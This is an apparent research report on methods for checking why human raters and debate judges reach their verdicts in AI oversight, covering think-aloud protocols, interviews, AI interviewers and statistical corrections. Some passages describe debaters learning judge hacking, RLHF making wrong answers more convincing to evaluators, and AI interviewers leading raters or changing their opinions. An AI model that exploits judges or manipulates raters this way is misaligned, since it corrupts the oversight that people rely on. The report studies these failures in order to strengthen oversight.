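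Selection and practice may also explain part of the debate judges' ten-point advantage in the study by Rahman and colleagues, because those judges were a chosen group who had already practised on consultancies. They were only slightly more accurate at the start (63.2%, compared with 61.4% before consultancy), but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

Rahman and colleagues also had two language models label the persuasion strategies in what the debaters and consultants wrote. The most common strategy in debates was presenting conflicting evidence, which both models found for about two-thirds of claims. These labels show what the debaters tried, but the judges may have responded to something else. The judges' final reasons, from 896 sessions, would be better evidence of what persuaded them.

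Even without reading those reasons, researchers can use the verdicts to estimate how far judges simply deferred to the consultant. When a consultant argued against their first answer, judges gave up a wrong answer 75% of the time, but they also gave up a right answer 51% of the time. Judges who always deferred would have switched every time, and judges who ignored the content of the argument would have switched equally often in both cases. The difference suggests that the content mattered, although judges may also have been less attached to their wrong answers.

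### Confidence without a reason

Carro and colleagues ran the newest of these studies, with 507 participants across five experiments. In the main debate experiment, 19 of 92 judges changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and four changed from right to wrong. That raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. But the judges had started below chance (50%), and their final accuracy was not clearly above it (the 95% interval is roughly 47% to 68%).

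In consultancy, 16 of 80 judges changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence was more informative after debate. Across several of the experiments, judges who reported at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. But a confidence score doesn't show why a judge was confident, and Carro and colleagues don't describe asking these judges for a written reason.

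One of their debates shows why a judge's reason would help. The question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them. The debater with the correct answer argued that a ban in 1973 constrained a "functioning market", and pointed to Concorde, but the ban came before Concorde entered service in 1976. A judge who noticed this might have doubted the correct answer, while one who missed it and chose that answer would have counted as a success for debate.

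Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges could apply what they had learned. Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then judged a related claim that the debaters had not discussed. They were right 58.4% of the time, again not clearly above chance. Even a higher score would not have clearly shown that they had learned from the debate, because the debaters had to argue consistently from a general position, such as that working supersonic aircraft did or did not exist. A judge who had only decided which debater to trust could therefore have answered the new question too.

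### When tone is good evidence

Trusting the more confident side can be reasonable. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from the tone, confidence or crispness of a message. It asks whether similar signals exist for AI models in expert domains. If honest debaters tend to sound surer because they have nothing to invent, a judge who can't check the facts is right to consider tone.

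Such a signal may stop working once developers train systems to win approval. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators working under a time limit. Khan and colleagues found that when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, more persuasive consultants lowered its accuracy, while more persuasive debaters raised it. This supports the idea that an opponent protects the judge from being misled, at least when the judge is a model and the debaters can quote from the text.

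Debaters may learn to exploit a judge's errors even when they face an opponent, a problem known as judge hacking. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters against a weaker model judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning but also led to judge hacking. If human judges rely on a crisp tone, a debater trained on their verdicts could learn to produce one, so a developer would want to find out which cues the judges use before training starts.

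### Adding reason checks to a debate study

Researchers could add three checks to an ordinary debate experiment. They could have some of the judges think aloud, ask which argument decided the verdict, and rerun the debate without that argument. Each judge should see only one debate, as in the main experiment by Carro and colleagues, so that the questions can't influence later verdicts. Judges shouldn't learn the correct answer until they have finished explaining their verdicts.

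The researchers choose some judges at random to think aloud and keep the others as a silent control group. The coding scheme needs to distinguish between judges' reasons for believing a debater. The remarks in this table are invented but refer to the Pashkov debate.

| Ground for the verdict | Example | Against a stronger persuader |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | "he leaves their invoice in the car… so he's framing them" | Fairly safe if the quotation is genuine and the judge has understood it |
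| The opponent's silence | "B never answers that" | Safe only if the opponent is equally capable |
| The debater's manner | "A sounds like they've read it properly" | Unsafe, because a debater can learn to sound that way |
| A hunch | "spy story, there'll be a twist" | Unsafe, because a debater can play to it |

After giving a final verdict, each judge highlights the passage that most influenced it and explains in one sentence what the passage shows. The form should also let judges answer that no single passage was decisive, that the other side failed to reply, or that they trusted one debater more. Without these options, a judge who went by tone will have to cite a plausible argument instead.

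Researchers can compare the highlighted passage with the judge's probabilities from each round. In the Pashkov debate, the probability for A rose by 39 percentage points after the round with the invoice, so a judge who named the invoice would be giving a plausible account. Researchers would have reason to doubt the account if the judge named a passage from a round in which the probabilities barely moved. Michael and colleagues have released their debates, so researchers could make the same comparison using those judges' comments and probabilities, without running a new experiment.

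The rerun applies the idea of a matched edit to a whole argument. New judges read one of four versions of the transcript, chosen at random:

1. The original debate.
2. The debate without the passage that earlier judges named, or any reply to it.
3. The debate without a different passage of similar length from the same side.
4. The debate with the named passage replaced by weaker evidence in the same tone.

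Suppose A wins 80% of verdicts on the original, 74% when the researchers remove the other passage, and 50% when they remove the one that earlier judges named. Removing the named passage therefore lowers A's share by 24 percentage points more than removing the other one, which supports those judges' reports. It doesn't show that they understood the passage, because judges might be swayed by an impressive quotation regardless of what it proves.

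The fourth version tests whether judges understand the evidence. In the Pashkov debate, A could leave out the lines about the invoice turning up in the stolen car and instead quote an earlier line in which Pashkov only pockets it, which doesn't frame anybody. If A's share falls to about 55%, most judges have evidently noticed that the evidence no longer supports the conclusion. If it stays at 76%, they are probably responding to the presence of a quotation or to A's confidence in it.

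New judges may also reach the same verdict without the argument that decided it for the original judge. A had already quoted the Cubans' complaint that a "fat little Russian" had framed them, and new judges who don't see the invoice might rely on that instead. A small drop is therefore weak evidence against the original judge's account. The rerun works best with debates in which the judge doesn't take part, because a judge's questions may refer to the missing passage, and the debaters would have answered differently without it.

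The researchers should run these checks on both right and wrong verdicts. Removing an argument that fooled people may be the more useful test for a developer, because it shows what a dishonest system could exploit.

The debate studies above used parts of this design, including written reasons, confidence scores and round-by-round probabilities, but none had judges think aloud or reran a debate without the argument that a judge had named. AISI knew of no earlier work on a related question: how much do small changes to the input alter the outcome of an oversight method with human participants? The third version of the transcript would help to answer it, since removing a minor passage should not change many verdicts.

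These studies also did not test whether judges who follow the argument resist a stronger persuader. Researchers could sort judges by the reasons they gave for their verdicts in a first debate, then show them all a second debate with a much more persuasive dishonest debater. If the judges who had cited evidence did no better than those who had trusted a debater's manner, judges' stated reasons would be a poor guide to whose verdicts a developer can rely on.

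## Sample sizes, costs and automation

Suppose one rater in ten takes "helpful" to mean "kind". A researcher who interviews 15 raters chosen at random has a 79% chance of meeting at least one of them. If a problem affects a share *p* of raters, one interview misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* interviews all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the problem at least once is therefore

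$$1-(1-p)^n$$

which is 0.79 when *p* is 0.10 and *n* is 15.

This assumes that the interviewer always notices the problem, but a confident misunderstanding can easily go unnoticed. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, therefore add *d*, the probability of noticing the problem when it occurs:

$$1-(1-dp)^n$$

The table gives the chance of spotting a problem at least once.

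| Raters affected | Cases noticed | 5 interviews | 15 interviews | 30 interviews |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | All | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 5% | Half | 12% | 32% | 53% |
| 10% | All | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 10% | Half | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 30% | All | 83% | >99% | >99% |
| 30% | Half | 56% | 91% | 99% |

Survey researchers typically do 5 to 15 interviews per round, according to the University of Michigan's *Cognitive Interviews Best Practices* (2007). That is enough to find a misunderstanding that three in ten raters share, but not one that affects one in twenty.

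Blair and Conrad also tested the effect of sample size directly. They took 60 survey questions, deliberately damaged the wording of each, and had ten interviewers try them on 90 people. The interviews revealed 210 different problems. Smaller samples drawn from the 90 interviews revealed an average of 47 problems with five interviews and 94 with 15. It took about 50 interviews to find 80% of the 210 problems. Serious problems turned up sooner, but with 25 interviews, about a fifth of the serious problems still had less than a 50% chance of being found.

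Some of the 210 problems may not have been real. Conrad and Blair's earlier work found that listeners often disagree about whether a respondent was confused, and more interviews also produce more false alarms. It is also uncertain which problems were serious, because the three experts who rated their impact barely agreed (an average correlation of 0.23). Rating guidelines also contain fewer terms than a 60-question survey has questions, and nobody has put flaws in them on purpose. Thirty interviews seems a sensible start for a developer. That number gives a 79% chance of catching a misunderstanding shared by one rater in ten, even if interviewers notice only half the cases.

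### Finding a problem and measuring it

One clear case is enough to show that a rater can misread the instructions. Estimating how many raters do so takes far more people, because the share varies a lot between small samples. If 3 raters out of 15 misread "helpful", the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 4% to 48%. Estimating a share of 10% to within three percentage points takes nearly 400 raters.

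A problem that doesn't show up in any of 15 interviews could still affect up to 18% of raters, at the usual 95% confidence level, even if interviewers notice every case. If they notice only half the cases, it could affect up to 36%.

A developer can use interviews to find the misunderstandings, then ask several hundred raters a short question about each. The locked-car question in the interview guide would work because a rater can answer it in seconds and nobody has to code the reply.

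### A sample budget

The budget below assumes that raters earn $20 an hour and staff cost $60. The rater rate is within the range paid in two recent studies. Wurgaft and colleagues paid $6.35 plus small bonuses for a session that typically took 34 minutes, or about $11 an hour. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, paid everyone $3, or $12 to $26 an hour depending on the version of the survey. The staff rate is a guess that each developer should replace.

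The other assumptions are:

- For interviews, 30 raters each get 45 minutes' pay. Blair and Conrad's interviews averaged 34 minutes, so this leaves time for setting up. Staff spend an hour running each interview, and two coders spend an hour each on the recording.
- For think-aloud, 52 raters judge ten pairs each in a 45-minute session, and about 400 of the 520 recordings are usable. Each usable recording contains three minutes of talk and takes 15 minutes to code. A second person codes a quarter of them. Another 40 raters judge ten pairs silently in half an hour, as a control group.
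- For written reasons, raters spend 30 seconds on each of 2,000 reasons, for judgments that the developer is already paying for. Coding takes a minute per reason, and a second person codes a quarter.

| Method | Rater time | Rater pay | Staff time | Staff cost | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 interviews | 22.5 hours | $450 | 90 hours | $5,400 | $5,850 |
| 400 think-aloud judgments | 59 hours | $1,180 | 125 hours | $7,500 | $8,680 |
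| 2,000 written reasons | 17 hours | $330 | 42 hours | $2,500 | $2,830 |

Staff time, mostly for coding, makes up almost nine-tenths of the total. The budget leaves out study design and any fees to a recruitment site. Using specialist raters would raise the total a lot. For example, paying lawyers $150 an hour would bring rater pay to about $14,700, nearly as much as the staff cost.

The silent control group is the cheapest part of the think-aloud study. With 400 judgments per group, the study can reliably detect only shifts of about ten percentage points or more in raters' choices. Adding only silent raters would help a little, but reliably detecting a smaller shift would also require more people thinking aloud, and coding all their recordings by hand would soon become too expensive.

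### Think-aloud with 640 people

Wurgaft and colleagues automated the coding. They recruited 640 people online to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Each person had three minutes for each of ten problems. No researcher was present. Software checked for a voice every 20 seconds and told people to talk more if they had been too quiet.

This produced 6,400 recordings, of which 4,947 were usable. Of the rest, 1,240 contained nothing relevant to the game, usually because the person had said little or nothing. The researchers dropped another 174 because at least half of the same person's recordings were already unusable, and 39 for technical reasons or because the problem repeated a practice one. A developer who runs think-aloud sessions without a researcher would probably lose a similar share. Raters who stay silent may be the ones who find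 a task hard or dull, so the remaining recordings may not represent everyone.

Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings. A language model then turned each transcript into a map of the calculations the person had tried, and a program checked the map for impossible steps. Two of the researchers also coded 50 recordings by hand, which took an average of eight and a quarter hours per person. The model coded all 4,947 recordings in under two hours for $74. At the researchers' pace, one person would have needed 816 hours, which would have cost about $49,000 at the staff rate above.

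The researchers tried seven models. Each agreed with the two human coders less than the humans agreed with each other, although the best models came fairly close. The choice of model also affected the findings. Using codes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers found that people who set one intermediate goal, such as making 4 × 6, were more likely to solve the problem than people who set none (65% against 53%). The pattern was weaker or not statistically significant with codes from two other models, which made more errors.

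People who thought aloud took 125 seconds per problem on average, while a silent group took 118. The same problems tended to be hard for both groups, so talking did not seem to change how people approached the game.

The method might not work as well for preferences. A program can check that 4 × 6 makes 24, but not whether "nice and thorough" refers to an answer's content or its length. The researchers also knew what kind of steps to look for, whereas a rater can choose between two answers in many ways. But the models they used are now out of date, and newer ones would probably code better.

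Choosing between gambles is somewhat closer to preference rating. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 72 people who thought aloud before each of 19 such choices. A language model wrote formulas to describe how each person chose, first from the choices alone and then from the choices and transcripts together. Adding the transcripts led to a formula that predicted choices better for 60% of people. For 69%, it changed the type of formula that worked best, for example to one that calculated a value for each gamble separately before comparing them.

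This suggests that transcripts contain information about how people choose that the choices alone do not. But Xie and colleagues don't report how often the type of formula would change if the model were run again without transcripts. With only 19 choices per person, it could change often.

### Checking the machine's codes

Developers usually check automated coding by measuring how often it agrees with human coders. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can mislead. Three trained people and five language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, applied 72 codes to 2,560 messages teachers had sent to an AI system. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of codes, the overlap was 0.52 among the people and 0.30 between the people and the models.

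An education researcher then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. When choosing between a person's codes and a model's, the researcher preferred the person's 51.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. A blind comparison like this is a useful addition to kappa because two coders can agree perfectly and both be wrong, for example if they both count every "thorough" as a remark about content. The human coders had discussed borderline cases together during training, so they may have agreed partly because they had adopted the same habits. However, the comparison relied on one expert, who may have had habits too.

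Models are better at labelling reasons one at a time than at estimating how common each reason is. Austin and colleagues asked a model to summarise why people supported letting undocumented immigrants stay in the United States. It described concern for families as highly prevalent and the lack of a criminal record as moderately prevalent. When the model labelled the comments individually, the figures were 13.5% for concern for families and 48.6% for the lack of a criminal record. The researchers checked 300 of these labels and found only four clearly wrong. A developer should therefore have the model label every reason and then count the labels, instead of asking it which reasons are most common.

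### Interviews led by an AI system

An AI system can also ask the questions. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a human or an AI interviewer. The chats were about times when the students had needed help with their studies, and both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide. The human interviewers had some training but were not experts, and the AI interviewer ran on a small model that the researchers hosted themselves.

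| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median length | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| How specific the answers were, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI interviewer collected more text mainly because it asked more questions. It took three seconds to produce a follow-up, while human interviewers took 39 seconds to read an answer and type one. That advantage would shrink in a spoken interview. The data don't show which kind of interviewer got more specific answers, since they are compatible with an advantage of 0.7 points for human interviewers or 0.4 points for the AI. The AI interviewer malfunctioned on the first day, repeating questions and in one case producing long irrelevant passages, and the researchers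 discarded its four interviews from that day.

Larger studies have compared AI interviewers with ordinary web surveys. In Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, 1,800 people answered questions about topics such as the economy, and a chatbot asked some of them to elaborate. Those people gave more specific answers to the opinion questions and explained themselves more often. In an earlier version of the paper, Barari and colleagues (2025) report that the chatbot's follow-up questions doubled the survey's average length from three minutes to six, and that slightly more people dropped out at the first question.

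Austin and colleagues compared an AI interviewer with a fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?", in a survey of 2,243 people. With the AI interviewer, people wrote more than twice as many words and gave about 0.7 more reasons each. Each interview cost less than one cent in computing. People who commented on the AI interviewer were mostly positive.

The interviews also changed some people's opinions. After answering a question about immigration, some people discussed it with the AI interviewer. When asked again later in the survey, they were 13 percentage points more likely to change their answer than people who had no follow-up. The fixed follow-up question produced a six-point increase. For a question about tariffs, the increases were eight points with the AI interviewer and three with the fixed question. This is another reason to interview raters only after their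 last judgment of the day.

Some of the extra reasons may not be useful. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) lists the chance for participants to reconsider their answers while talking as an advantage, but a reason that a rater first thinks of during the interview can't explain the earlier choice.

It is also unclear whether AI interviewers ask good follow-up questions. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI systems that interview people by voice, found the evidence inconclusive. In *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children*, models asking children about an event used fewer of the recommended open-ended prompts than trained people did. None of these studies interviewed people about how they had chosen between two AI answers. For now, *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) sensibly recommends using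 AI interviewers for short, focused, low-risk interviews, with human oversight.

### When the model supplies the reason

Suppose a rater says, "B is more thorough", and an AI interviewer replies, "So B covered more of what the user needed?" The rater may agree even if they only meant that B was longer. The interviewer has then introduced a reason about substance into the transcript. If the developer uses the same model to code the transcript, the model will probably accept that reason, and nobody will notice its source.

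Barari and colleagues found evidence that respondents accept suggestions like this too easily. In one version of their survey, the chatbot assigned each answer to a category and asked the respondent to confirm it. When the categories were reasons for respondents' views of the economy, respondents confirmed 96% of them. Human coders who read a sample of the answers agreed with only 67%. Respondents know more than coders about what they meant, which may explain part of the gap. But coders also judged that 10% to 40% of answers, depending on the question, fitted none of the categories, while respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time.

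Telling an AI interviewer not to lead people isn't enough. Austin and colleagues told theirs to ask no leading questions and at most three follow-ups, but it sometimes asked more. It is safer to have the model choose from a short list of neutral follow-ups, such as "Which part made you say that?" and "Can you say more?" The researcher can then count a reason only if the rater mentioned it before the interviewer did.

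If the model writes its own questions, those questions need checking. *SparkMe* (2026) uses a language model to look for interviewer questions that introduce new content, assume something the person hasn't said, or judge an answer. A developer could also tell one copy of the interviewer that raters probably care about accuracy and another that they probably care about length, then randomly assign raters to the two copies. If the two groups give different reasons, the interviewer is influencing them.

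### Correcting the machine's count

A developer can combine cheap coding of everything with careful coding of a small sample. Suppose a model codes 10,500 written reasons for whether they mention accuracy. People also code 500 of these, chosen at random, without seeing the model's codes. The model finds accuracy in 30% of the 10,000 reasons that nobody else coded. In the checked 500, it finds accuracy in 31% and people find it in 24%, so the model is overcounting by seven percentage points. Subtracting the excess gives

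$$30\% + (24\% - 31\%) = 23\%$$

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this method for many kinds of estimate. For averages and percentages, it is the same as the difference estimator that survey statisticians already used. The method requires no assumption about how good the model is, but people must check a random sample of the reasons. If they check only the reasons that look difficult, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

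The standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{f-Y}^2}{n}}$$

where *N* is the number of unchecked reasons and *n* the number of checked ones. For each reason, *f* is 1 if the model finds accuracy and 0 if it does not, and *Y* is the same for the human coders. The first variance describes how much the model's codes vary, and the second how much the difference between the model's code and the human code varies.

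Suppose that in the checked sample, the model alone finds accuracy in 9% of reasons and people alone find it in 2%. The variance of the difference is then 0.11 − 0.07², or about 0.105, and the variance of the model's codes is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. So

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.21}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.105}{500}} \approx 0.015$$

and the estimate is 23%, give or take three percentage points. Using the 500 human codes alone would give 24%, give or take 3.7 points. To get the same precision without the model, people would have to code about 790 reasons. The saving is modest because the model and the human coders still disagree on 11% of reasons.

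With more disagreement, the correction can do harm. In this example, if they disagreed on more than about 18% of reasons, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the human codes alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to multiply the model's codes by a weight λ:

$$\text{estimate} = \lambda \times 30\% + (24\% - \lambda \times 31\%)$$

Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 uses only the human codes. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate even if the model is biased, and a well-chosen λ makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the human codes alone.

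*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that replacing the model's codes with human ones only for the reasons that people have checked can leave the estimate biased. Here this method would give 29.7%, because the model's overcounting would remain in the 10,000 unchecked reasons.

The correction also applies only to the group the sample came from. If the model overcounts accuracy as a reason mainly when the chosen answer is long, the developer needs separate checked samples of long and short answers before comparing the two groups. At a minute per reason and $60 an hour, each sample of 500 costs about $500, while coding all 10,500 reasons by hand would cost $10,500.

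## Changing the rating task in response

Once a developer knows where raters' judgments go wrong, the next step is to change the task and check that the change worked.

| Finding | Change to try | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters misread a criterion | Rewrite it, or split it into two questions | Interview new raters, then randomly assign others to the old or new wording |
| Raters skip text | Shorten the answers, or have raters judge them in parts | Plant an error near the end and count how many raters catch it |
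| Raters can't tell which answer is correct | Give them tools, time or expert help, or stop asking them | Include pairs with a known right answer |
| A surface feature sways raters without their noticing | Balance it across the pairs, or correct for it statistically | Test the new reward model on matched edits |
| Raters have no real preference | Let them declare a tie | Show some pairs twice |

Some criteria cause trouble because they are too vague, not because raters misread them. Cho and colleagues at first let raters decide for themselves which answer suited a voice assistant. Some raters found this too open-ended, so the researchers added a list of criteria that raters could consult and told them it wasn't exhaustive.

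Shortening the answers is risky if users will get long ones, because raters may like a short answer for reasons that don't apply to the full version. Having raters judge a long answer in parts avoids this, but they may then miss a contradiction between the parts.

Raters may need more than expertise to judge correctness. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that even experts can take shortcuts when judging citations, and suggests clear rubrics or reading tools that show raters the key passages of a cited source. A search engine is a weaker remedy, because people who used one in an oversight experiment became more confident even in wrong answers. If raters still do little better than chance on pairs with known answers, the developer should get correctness labels from specialists or automatic tests. The original raters can keep judging whether an explanation is easy to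 follow.

### Correcting for length

Suppose matched edits show that padding sways raters. A developer can add a length term to the Bradley–Terry formula while training the reward model, much as Chatbot Arena does for its leaderboard:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[(r_A-r_B)+\gamma(L_A-L_B)]}}$$

Here *L* is an answer's length in hundreds of words and γ is the effect of length on raters. The developer later scores answers using only *r*. Estimating γ from the matched edits is safer, because an estimate from ordinary choices will include the value of the extra information in longer answers. If 100 words of padding raise an answer's win rate from 50% to 57%, γ is log(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28.

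This corrects for the raters' bias, but the reward model may still learn to score length if the longer answers in the data are usually better. Suppose raters always choose the one correct answer in each of 1,000 pairs, and that answer is the longer one in 800 of them. A reward model that scored only length would predict 80% of the choices. Adding 600 pairs in which the correct answer is shorter would reduce that to 50%.

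Counting each of the existing 200 such pairs four times would also balance the data, without new labels. The cost is precision. A standard formula for the effective sample size, where *w* is the weight of each pair, gives

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{(800 + 200\times4)^2}{800 + 200\times4^2} = 640$$

so the 1,000 weighted labels are worth about 640 ordinary ones.

### Ties

A rater who thinks two answers are equally good is giving the developer information, while a rater who can't tell which is better is not. The form should offer both options. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, excluded "can't tell" responses and gave a method for training on ties. A tie counts as half a vote for each answer, so the training loss is

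$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log P - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-P)$$

where *P* is the predicted probability that the rater prefers A. The loss is lowest when *P* is one half, so each tie pulls the two scores together.

Not every unstable choice should count as a tie. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They also cite research in which adding an "I don't know" option to surveys greatly changed the distribution of answers.

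Raters may also use the tie button to save effort. A developer can check for this by planting an error in one answer of some pairs. If raters often call those pairs equal, they probably aren't reading carefully.

### Evidence from revised survey questions

Survey researchers have tested whether rewriting a question after cognitive interviews improves it. In *An experimental test of the effectiveness of cognitive interviewing in pretesting questionnaires*, Lenzner, Hadler and Neuert (2022) studied a question that asked people to rate their financial knowledge from 1 to 7. In ten interviews, some people took this to mean knowledge of things like the stock market, while others thought of managing their own money. The survey's designers had meant both, so the researchers added a definition and randomly assigned 2,200 people to the original or revised question.

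| | Original | Revised |
|---|---:|---:|
| Thought mainly of complex finance | 26.2% | 22.0% |
| Thought mainly of their own money | 37.8% | 43.4% |
| Thought of both, as intended | 33.9% | 32.7% |
| Average self-rating | 4.28 | 4.42 |
| Correlation with careful financial behaviour | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with life satisfaction | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The interviews had found a real problem. Among people who got the original question, those who thought of complex finance rated themselves 3.74 on average, and those who thought of their own money rated themselves 4.52. But adding the definition did not lead more people to consider both. The correlations, which should rise if the new question measures financial knowledge better, did not increase significantly either.

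Lenzner and colleagues suggest that people may have skipped the definition, or that it drew attention to personal finance because most of it was about that. Rating guidelines could have the same fault. If a definition of "helpful" gives six examples about facts and one about kindness, raters may conclude kindness hardly counts. The researchers think two separate questions might have worked better, and recommend at least two rounds of testing.

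They also describe two earlier experiments. Willis and Schechter used interviews to predict how rewording five questions would change the answers, and surveys confirmed the predictions for four of them. Forsyth and colleagues revised 12 questions after interviews and other checks. Interviewers reported that respondents had fewer problems with the new versions, but the interviewers themselves had more, such as difficulty reading the questions aloud. Because the researchers used several methods to find the faults, it is unclear how much the interviews contributed.

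### Whether interviews predict bad data

Having experts in questionnaire design read the draft is cheaper than interviewing. *A Comparison Of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions* (Maitland, 2015) compared how well several methods predicted the accuracy of answers. Expert review alone explained 36% of the variation in accuracy between questions, cognitive interviews alone explained 7%, and the two together explained 41%. Interviews did better on other measures, and were among the best predictors of how often people failed to answer a question or gave an inadequate answer.

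*How Accurately Do Different Evaluation Methods Predict the Reliability of Survey Questions?* (2016) also supports combining methods. Interviews, expert review and three standardised or computer-based checks together predicted the reliability of answers as accurately as the full set of seven methods tested. The other two methods were coding what people said during real survey interviews and timing their answers.

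Different methods of evaluating questions can also identify different ones as bad. In *Evaluating Survey Questions*, Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau tested 15 questions, some of which they had deliberately made worse. The methods mostly ranked the questions differently, although the rankings from 45 cognitive interviews agreed fairly well with estimates of validity. An expert review of the rating guidelines is therefore a sensible first step, but it can't replace talking to raters.

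Neither method shows that a rewrite is better than the original. Fowler (2004) argues that it is hard to tell just by looking at two wordings whether they will produce different results, let alone which is better, and recommends trying both on comparable groups. Under the U.S. Census Bureau's *Appendix A2*, a split-panel test of this kind satisfies the requirement to test a questionnaire before use, but an expert review does not.

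### How layout changes a trained model

Splitting a task can change the labels even if the instructions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 people labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same definitions, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

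| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

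The researchers then trained copies of BERT, a small, older language model, on the labels from each layout and tested them on labels from all five layouts combined. Accuracy at detecting offensive language, averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets, ranged from 77.2% for the model trained on the one-screen labels to 80.2% for the best of the others. For hate speech, accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, and the one-screen model was not the worst.

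The experiment doesn't show which layout produces more accurate labels, because there were no correct labels to compare with. Kern and colleagues also suspect that people who had to go through all the tweets twice had grown tired by the second pass. A developer who splits "Which answer is better?" into separate questions about accuracy and tone should therefore vary the order of the questions between raters and avoid comparing the new labels directly with the old ones.

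### Teaching raters a rule

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether training people or rewording the question could make them judge by a chosen rule. Participants compared two short routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. The researchers wanted some participants to judge the points earned on the route shown, and others to judge how good the driving decisions were. The two can conflict, just as winning the lottery is a good outcome even if buying the ticket was a bad decision.

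Participants learned the point values before judging, but the learning algorithm received only their choices and had to infer the values. The researchers could then check how well a vehicle using the inferred values would drive.

In the first experiment, with about 40 people per group, showing people the relevant score beside each route made their choices fit the intended rule better. The values inferred from those choices also led to good driving more often. But a real developer can't show raters such a score, because it depends on the values the system is supposed to learn.

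The next experiment, with ten people per group, taught the rule instead, and choices again moved towards it. Training people to judge decisions improved what the algorithm learned, but training them to add up points made it worse, even though they followed the rule more closely. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of working out the true values from comparisons of points alone. Better compliance with instructions is therefore not enough to show that rater training has worked.

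Changing only the question had a smaller effect. The researchers asked nine people "Which path do you prefer?", nine others which path had "better immediate outcomes", and nine more which path reflected "better decision-making". Only the wording about outcomes shifted choices significantly, though both new questions helped the algorithm learn. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly moved people towards a different one.

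Training in one game carried over to a different game for the points rule but not for the harder decision rule, perhaps because learning the harder rule tired people out. The groups were small, and the rules differ only when people judge a sequence of actions, whereas most preference judgments about AI answers concern a single reply. The results are therefore better evidence that wording and training matter than evidence of what raters should be told.

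### Training on reasons as well as labels

A developer could also use written reasons to train the reward model, for example by having it predict the rater's reason before giving a score. Suppose a rater prefers an answer with headings because the other answer has the wrong date. A model trained only on the label might learn to score answers with headings higher. Learning to predict the rater's reason should make its scores depend more on dates.

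Training a reward model on raters' reasons could backfire if length or tone influenced their choices but they gave more respectable reasons. The reward model would then learn to describe long answers as "more accurate", and its explanations would hide the bias. To test whether the reasons help, the developer could train three reward models: one on labels alone, one on labels with the raters' reasons, and one on the same labels with reasons written by a language model that was told only which answer had won. If the last two perform equally well, the raters' knowledge of their own choices did not improve the reward model.

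### Whose preferences the labels record

If a developer trains raters to apply its own definition of "helpful", the labels may reflect only what the developer already wanted. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged something close to this in their 2022 account of RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* reports that they wrote of "aligning to our preferences" and favoured raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) describe RLHF as both content moderation and a survey, and argue that the designers' norms are so deeply embedded that outsiders struggle to scrutinise them.

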